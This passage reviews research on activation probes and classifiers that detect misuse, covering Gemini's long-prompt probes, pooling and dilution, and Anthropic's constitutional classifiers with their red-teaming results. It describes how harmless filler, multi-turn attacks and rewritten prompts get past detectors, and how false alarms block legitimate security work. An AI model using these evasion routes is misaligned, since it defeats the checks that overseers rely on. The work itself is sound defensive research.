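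Li and Harris tried a similar transfer from a harmful prompt to a harmless one about repairing security flaws. The model began with "I am not capable of providing tutorials" and then outlined how to repair the flaws. This is only one example, but a random change of the same size did not produce the refusal-like opening.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) comes close to the first part of this test. As the reasoning text grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the refusal signal in Qwen3-14B weakened on harmful requests and barely changed on harmless ones. Without a separate measure of whether the model recognized harm, the weaker signal could reflect less recognition or only less refusal. Reasoning text may also affect a model differently than residents' minutes would.

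In one condition, Fu and colleagues measured how 15 models responded to 100 openly harmful requests placed in long texts. The average rate of safe responses fell from 100% with no added text to 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Gemini-3-flash's rate fell much further, from 100% to 72% and then 55%. Any response that did not fully carry out the request counted as safe, so these rates include cases where the model overlooked the request.

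Outside researchers cannot read Gemini's activations, so they would have to probe an open model. Among the six open models, DeepSeek-v3.2 fell furthest, to 92% at 64,000 tokens. That is only eight failures in 100 requests, so a probe study would need many more requests to find out why such a model answered.

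## Google DeepMind's misuse detectors for Gemini

Google DeepMind has built probes that use Gemini's activations to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The existing designs they tried worked on short prompts, but two missed most of the attacks in very long ones.

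A probe adds little to the cost of running Gemini because it uses activations the model already computes. Having a second language model check every prompt could double that cost. The team's best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as such a check.

### Short prompts for training, huge ones for testing

The training data consisted of 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 attacks that developed over several messages. Some test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make them, the researchers took a short request, had Gemini recall public code related to it, and added that code until the prompt almost reached Gemini's length limit. They put attack requests at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The harmless long prompts contained ordinary coding requests from users.

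The team removed long attacks whose wording also appeared in the training data. The published percentages are consistent with a final test set of 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts.

To compare detectors, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates on the different kinds of prompt, eᵢ, into a weighted average:

error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. False alarms on ordinary prompts have the largest weight because attacks are so rare that even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than there are attacks.

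The team set each probe's single threshold by minimising this error on a separate set of short prompts. Long prompts therefore affected neither the training of most probes nor their thresholds.

### Four pooling rules

A probe gives each token j a harm score vⱼ, then combines the scores into one score S for the whole prompt. The simplest pooling rule is the mean over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ

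An attention-weighted probe also learns a second score, aⱼ, for how much each token should count:

S = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

This is the softmax from the first section, applied inside the probe. A maximum ignores everything except the highest-scoring token:

S = maxⱼ vⱼ

The rolling-window rule takes an attention-weighted average over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

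S = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with both sums over the 10 tokens ending at t

Except in the simplest probes, the activations first pass through a small neural network, then several heads, each with its own weights, produce scores that the probe adds up.

Suppose 20 consecutive tokens of a harmful request score +8 and every filler token scores −2. With 80 filler tokens, the mean is

(20 × 8 − 80 × 2) / 100 = 0

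The best 10-token window still scores +8 because it contains only request tokens. The table also includes an attention-weighted probe, in which the request tokens' attention scores are 6 points higher than the filler's.

| Filler tokens | Mean | Attention-weighted | Maximum | Best 10-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 | −1.8 | 6.9 | 8 | 8 |
| 20,000 | −2.0 | 0.9 | 8 | 8 |
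| 900,000 | −2.0 | −1.9 | 8 | 8 |

The mean moves towards the filler's score, much as irrelevant facts moved people's judgements towards the middle. Attention weighting delays this decline. With a lead of 6 points, the score reaches zero at about 32,000 filler tokens. Keeping it above zero at 900,000 tokens would take a lead of about 9.3 points.

Taking the maximum score resists dilution, but false alarms accumulate over tokens as they did over chunks in Chen and colleagues' test. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and the errors are independent, a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance of a false alarm. Averaging scores within windows reduces the effect of isolated errors. In a ten-token window, one harmless token that scores +8 and nine that score −2 have an average of −1. This protection is weaker if the stray token also gets a high attention weight. A 6-point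 lead in attention score would raise the window's score to 7.8.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

The table shows how the main designs performed, along with three Gemini models that simply received instructions to classify the prompt.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
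| Attention-weighted | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Maximum, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 38.1% |
| Trained with attention weights, tested with a maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 21.9% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
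| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 3.7% |

Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window probe for further experiments. It missed about 7 of the 231 long attacks, so its true miss rate could be between about 1% and 6%.

All these probes used activations from the same layer of the same model. The selected probe detected 97% of the long attacks with few false alarms, so the activations still contained the evidence of harm, and the mean probe lost it by averaging. When the request came first, the code after it could not have changed the activations at the request, because a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. Code that came before the request could have changed them, but evidently not enough to hide most attacks.

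The mean probe's hit rate of 0.9% and false alarm rate of 0.5% give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2. It could barely tell long attacks from long harmless prompts, and a lower threshold would probably not have fixed this. The selected probe's d′ is about 4.1 and the 10-head maximum's is about 4.0, so the two distinguish long attacks from long harmless prompts about equally well. The maximum's extra false alarms come mainly from a threshold that is too low for long text, probably because it was set on short prompts. The highest of 900,000 scores tends to exceed the highest of a few hundred.

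A second set of results supports this explanation. Kramár and colleagues also chose thresholds after lowering the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1, which favours higher thresholds. For the probe trained with attention weights and tested with a maximum, false alarms on long harmless prompts fell from 44% to 4%, while missed long attacks rose only from zero to 2%. But missed short attacks rose from 8% to 24%. A separate threshold for long prompts might avoid that trade-off, although the paper reports only one threshold per probe. The new weighting may also have led them to choose a different version of the probe.

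The 82% figure also depends on which version was chosen. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on short prompts. Results for the maximum-based designs varied widely between versions, so 82% shows how badly such a design can perform on long text, but other versions may do much better.

### When a maximum is the wrong choice

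The best pooling rule depends on whether the evidence lies in a few words or throughout the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes that look for conversations, such as medical ones, that could have serious consequences. Attention-weighted and mean pooling mostly beat max pooling and a 40-token rolling window. The researchers suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. Max pooling did relatively well on one set of medical records, where particular words may have been enough.

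Their attention probe still showed signs of dilution. It sometimes gave a harmful request a lower score when a harmless one, such as planning a three-day itinerary for Barcelona, came first. In another prompt, about a signal jammer, the probe gave the word "jammer" a high harm score but put most of its attention on "research purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

Other tests of pooling also gave mixed results. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), max pooling worked best for detecting social and governance topics, while using the last token alone worked best for environmental ones. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that max pooling did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, but the probes were trained only on last tokens. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*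 (2026) reports that learned attention weights did worse than a plain mean at judging models' answers.

A compromise between a mean and a maximum is to weight each token by its own harm score:

S = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(τvⱼ) / Σₖ exp(τvₖ)

McKenzie and colleagues had used a rule of this kind. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that the score stayed at 57, far above a threshold of 6, as they added up to 256 harmless sentences. The effect of dilution on this *harm-weighted pool* depends on the length of the text and on τ, which sets how strongly high scores dominate, though Bosco and Srinivasan describe the pool as unaffected. In the worked example with τ at 1, 900,000 filler tokens would reduce the score from 8 to about 1.3.

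Bosco and Srinivasan also found that a mean probe with a recalibrated threshold caught every harmful prompt at the same lengths, with a 1% false alarm rate. Their filler scored well above typical harmless prompts, so even heavily diluted attacks stayed above the new threshold. The Gemini results suggest that recalibrating the threshold fails when the filler resembles the harmless prompts and is far longer than the request.

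### Training on long prompts

Training an attention-weighted probe on long prompts cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, presumably because it learned to give the request more weight relative to the filler. The probe's weighted error was then slightly lower than the selected probe's.

However, training cost about 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. A developer might accept that cost for one final probe, but trying many designs would be expensive.

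Training a probe takes little compute, so the team was able to use AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from an attention-weighted probe and, without any instruction to use a maximum, produced a final design that uses the highest and lowest values across the prompt. This probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. It was trained only on short prompts, but the scores that guided the search included errors on long ones, so it is weaker evidence that a design can learn from short text alone.

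After training, a long prompt adds little cost. Even an attention-weighted probe does not have to go back over earlier tokens. It keeps a running average A for each head and updates it with each new token:

new A = A + β(v − A)

Here v is the new token's harm score and β is its share of the total attention weight so far. Each head has to store only A and the running total of the weights.

### Prompted models and cascades

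The prompted Gemini models also missed some long attacks, and the smallest, Flash-Lite, missed more than half. Flash missed fewer than Pro, mainly because Pro had a higher threshold for flagging a prompt. Their sensitivity (d′) on long prompts was nearly equal, at about 4.0 for Flash and 3.9 for Pro. Flash-Lite's d′ was about 2.7, so it was also worse at distinguishing attacks from other prompts.

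The team tested eight alternatives to its original prompt on short text. None reduced both missed attacks and false alarms, and most of the differences between prompts were trade-offs between the two errors. Gupta and Tanwisuth similarly found that system prompts changed the threshold for refusal much more than they changed sensitivity.

A *cascade* uses the probe for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It needs two thresholds:

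- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes as harmless.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
- If the score falls between them, the language model decides.

Because the probe costs almost nothing, the cost of the cascade depends mainly on how many prompts reach the language model. Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either alone. The reported share of prompts sent to Flash is 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The differences in error are uncertain because the confidence intervals for most settings overlap.

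McKenzie and colleagues tested a simpler version. They took the prompts whose probe scores were closest to the median, scored them with a language model as well, and averaged the two scores. This usually did better than either the probe or the language model alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. With their strongest model, Llama-3.3-70B, it did not do better than the model alone but came close with much less computation.

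A cascade helps with attacks the probe would otherwise miss only if their scores fall in the uncertain range, where prompts are sent to the language model. In the worked example, the mean probe gives the harmful request in 900,000 filler tokens almost exactly the same score as pure filler. The cascade would pass that prompt as clearly harmless without sending it to the language model. It therefore still needs a pooling rule that preserves the signal.

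### A dangerous topic or a harmful aim

A probe can find the right passage and still misjudge it. Someone investigating a malicious program and someone planning to spread it may use the same technical words. In *The Entanglement Wall*, the independent researcher Schwarz (2026) argues that a probe may respond to the risky topic the two requests share and miss that they ask for different things.

Schwarz built probes for five open models from 100 plainly harmful and 100 ordinary requests. Each probe takes the maximum score over a request's tokens, and he set its threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. The main test used 70 pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic in similar wording. The table also includes 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a public test with some innocent questions that contain alarming words.

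| Model | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Legitimate partners blocked, of 70 | XSTest prompts blocked, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 0 |

The probes passed nearly all the XSTest prompts but blocked most of the legitimate requests on dangerous topics. In 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, they scored the harmful request higher than the legitimate one. But scores varied so much between topics that a single threshold could not separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. Even after Schwarz reset the threshold using some of the pairs, the error rates for harmful and legitimate requests in the remaining pairs averaged between 23% and 33%.

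Training on matched pairs helped much more. Three kinds of classifier trained on matched pairs from three of the models had average error rates of only 4% to 11% on pairs they had not seen. The activations therefore contain information that separates the harmful requests from the legitimate ones, but the first probes had not learned to use it. Broad training data do little to train a probe to use it, because even two classifiers that used only words or strings of letters separated the broad harmful and harmless sets almost perfectly. Those two classifiers did little better than chance on the pairs.

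Schwarz's requests were short and synthetic, and the models were much smaller than Gemini, so the 69 blocked requests do not predict how Google's probes behave. Kramár and colleagues tested a similar weakness with harmless security questions that experts chose because they resembled attacks. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of these, about ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. This is far better than the result in Schwarz's test, perhaps because the probe's training included questions of this kind. Still, people who do legitimate security work would face many more false alarms than other users, and those false alarms have the least weight in the weighted error.

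None of these tests uses harmless prompts that are both long and about a risky topic. The long harmless prompts in the Gemini study came from ordinary coding requests. If a security team submitted a large codebase and asked where an attacker could break in, the probe would have to handle a risky topic and nearly a million tokens, any of which might trigger a false alarm.

### Attackers and live use

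The selected probe was weaker against attacks that did not state their aim plainly in one message. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, but it had been trained on only 41 such examples. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector, and they cite research suggesting that preventing such attacks may be impossible.

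Google has deployed probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini, and the team calls the deployment successful. But the paper reports no detection or false alarm rates from live traffic, so the evidence for how well the probes work still comes from test sets.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a later laboratory study, offers a possible improvement. It tested probes on sets of malicious prompts they had not been trained on. Adding an instruction after the user's text to classify the input consistently improved detection. Most of the gain in ranking came from asking for a classification at all, while naming the actual criterion helped keep false alarms low. The tests used chat-style prompts, and nobody has shown that the same instruction would help a probe find one harmful request in a million tokens of code.

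## Anthropic's classifiers that read request and answer together

Google DeepMind's probes check the user's prompt. Anthropic also checks the answer, where filler is less useful for hiding harm. An answer that helps someone poison a neighbour has to contain the instructions, however much harmless text the user puts around the request. But some answers are clear only when read with the prompt. For example, "Use the second one, and double the amount" could refer to vitamins or to poison.

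*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes classifiers that judge the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not other harms such as fraud.

### Separate checks on prompt and answer

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the earlier system from two retrained language models. One read only the prompt, and the other read only the answer. After each token of the answer, the second model estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

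The classifiers are named after their "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that defines permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote training examples of permitted and forbidden content, and the researchers translated and paraphrased them to add variety. They also generated some long prompts and conversations with several messages, which may have helped against dilution, as long training prompts did for one of the Gemini probes.

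The second classifier never received the prompt, so filler there could not directly dilute its evidence. But the answer can also contain filler. A chatbot working through the residents' minutes would write mostly about drains and parking. Sharma and colleagues found that training the classifier on its highest estimate of harm so far, which later harmless text cannot lower, helped.

In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Later testing showed that attackers could get past them with exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself.

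### Judging the answer beside its prompt

An *exchange classifier* checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Each check covers the whole conversation so far, but the classifier stores its calculations for earlier text so it doesn't have to repeat them. Cunningham and colleagues used their existing prompt classifier for this without special training. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers because a larger model read the answers.

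Including the prompt also brings back its filler. In the idealised attention head from the first section, a 20-token request that scores 3 points above 20,000 filler tokens gets 2% of the attention. If the model then writes 500 tokens of harmful answer with the same lead in score, the harmful share becomes

520·e³ / (520·e³ + 20,000) = 34%

With 900,000 filler tokens it would be only 1%. By this reasoning, filler should degrade an exchange classifier less than a prompt classifier, and should degrade a classifier that reads only the answer even less when the answer is plainly harmful. Cunningham and colleagues note that a developer could run both kinds together, though they tested the exchange classifier alone.

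The researchers tested it by *red-teaming*, in which a developer invites people to attack its system. Participants could earn tens of thousands of dollars for a method that extracted answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers classed an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it worked on more than five of the eight questions. An attack worked on a question if the answer it extracted scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

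The table includes two later systems that also classify the answer together with its prompt. The two-stage system uses a small exchange classifier to select which exchanges a larger classifier should check. The final system uses a probe for that first step.

| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Cost relative to earlier system | Refusals on real traffic |
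|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The separate classifiers had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about 0.019 per thousand. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, or about 0.009 per thousand. The two systems guarded different models, which could explain some of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since the earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

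The small counts are a bigger problem. If the two systems were equally hard to break, and each query had the same independent chance of success, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger when all three systems that judge the exchange as a whole are pooled. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large in their favour would occur by chance only about one time in 20. However, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, so the pooled comparison is also confounded.

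### Training a probe to wait for the harm

The final system's probe takes activations from every layer of the Claude model it guards and gives each token a harm score. Training it is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to score the exchange before it is complete.

Suppose two training examples begin with the same forty pages of meeting minutes. In one, the model then writes poisoning instructions, and in the other it writes only about drains. If training pushes the probe to match the final label at every token, the probe will learn to give the minutes a 50% chance of being harmful, although they are harmless.

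Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training. The first was to average the scores, z, over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

As in the rolling-window probe for Gemini, averaging keeps one odd word from setting off an alarm.

The second change was to the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Instead of counting the error at every position equally, the researchers weighted it by

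wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

with τ set to 1. Positions that the probe scores as most harmful therefore count most. Take a harmful exchange in which 980 positions score −5 and 20 score +3. The 980 harmless-looking positions get less than 2% of the total weight, so the probe can keep calling them harmless at almost no penalty.

The same weights also penalize false alarms. If one position in a harmless exchange of 1,000 positions scores +3 and the rest score −5, that position gets about 75% of the weight. This suits a system in which a single alarm stops the rest of the answer.

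These weights resemble the harm-weighted pool that McKenzie and colleagues used, but they apply only during training and do not combine scores into a verdict. After training, the probe compares a running average of scores with its threshold as the model writes. Recent tokens have the most weight in this average, and tokens from pages earlier hardly affect it. If each new token made up about 12% of the average, roughly equivalent to a 16-token window, 20 harmful tokens at +8 would raise it from the filler's −2 to about 7.2. The result would be the same after 80 filler tokens or 900,000, unless the filler had changed the activations behind the scores.

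To find out whether both changes were necessary, the researchers trained versions of the probe without one or both of them (an *ablation*). They tested these versions on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges from participants whose attacks were not in the training data. Each change helped on its own, and using both worked best. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and versions that used fewer layers did worse.

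A window of about 16 tokens also beat both no averaging and much longer windows. The longer windows may have done worse because averaging in more harmless tokens dilutes a harmful passage.

The probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. This resembles Schwarz's finding that a probe can respond to a dangerous topic without distinguishing harmful aims from harmless ones. Averaging their scores stopped more attacks than using either alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

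### Cost and flags on real traffic

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. For those exchanges, the system weights the two scores almost equally. The full system uses 3.5% as much computing as the earlier system, or about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1% of that needed to run Claude.

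Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier system's 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore be due to something other than the new design. The final system also flagged slightly more queries than the exchange classifier alone, so its clearest advantage is that it needs less compute.

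Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the 0.05% is not a false alarm rate. It is also an average over all traffic, and the rate could be much higher among long conversations, which give the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Little direct evidence about filler

Cunningham and colleagues did not vary the amount of harmless text around a request. Their participants could use any kind of attack, and attacks that surrounded a request with harmless text could also change the request itself. The study therefore can't show how much, if any, of a fall in successful attacks came from better resistance to distractor text.

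The ablation has the same limitation. The researchers cut its exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, about the length of the residents' minutes, and did not report results by length. They also set the thresholds on a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, most of which are presumably much shorter. This matters because some Gemini probe designs with thresholds set on short prompts raised many false alarms on long ones.

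The main reason to expect this design to resist filler is therefore how it works. The probe uses a running average, so thousands of earlier scores cannot dilute those of a harmful passage as they would in a mean over the whole text. The second-stage classifier is still a language model that must process the filler, and many such classifiers lost recall as texts grew in Chen and colleagues' tests. A direct test would keep a harmful request and its answer fixed, lengthen the harmless prompt around them, and record when each part of the system raised an alarm.

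A classifier that checks answers can also react only after the model has begun a harmful one. The researchers who tested the probe counted an alarm at any point in the answer as a successful defence, which they acknowledge may understate how many attacks succeed. The system must also stop the answer once the classifier flags it. During the 2025 red-teaming, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag.

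### Anthropic's filters in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's filters caught far more than rare requests about weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model released in two versions in June. Fable, the general-use version, had filters for areas such as cybersecurity. If a filter flagged a query, a less capable model answered it. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, and they intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is not comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and the new filters covered more topics.

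Anthropic then added a classifier that blocked one known jailbreak in over 99% of cases, Poireault (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August, the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

Fable 5.1 had stronger hacking abilities than Fable 5, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. The model's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses, although they raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic was still trying to make the classifiers both harder to evade and less prone to false alarms. Changing the threshold alone cannot do both, so the classifiers would need to get better at distinguishing harmful uses from harmless ones.

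Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) explains that the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its safeguards. Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, is available only to approved organisations.

Three weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out the company's voluntary safety measures, including a pause on the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

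The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The release pause is stronger evidence about the filters, since Anthropic accepted a commercial cost because of their shortcomings. However, it does not show whether those shortcomings included difficulty with long harmless text.
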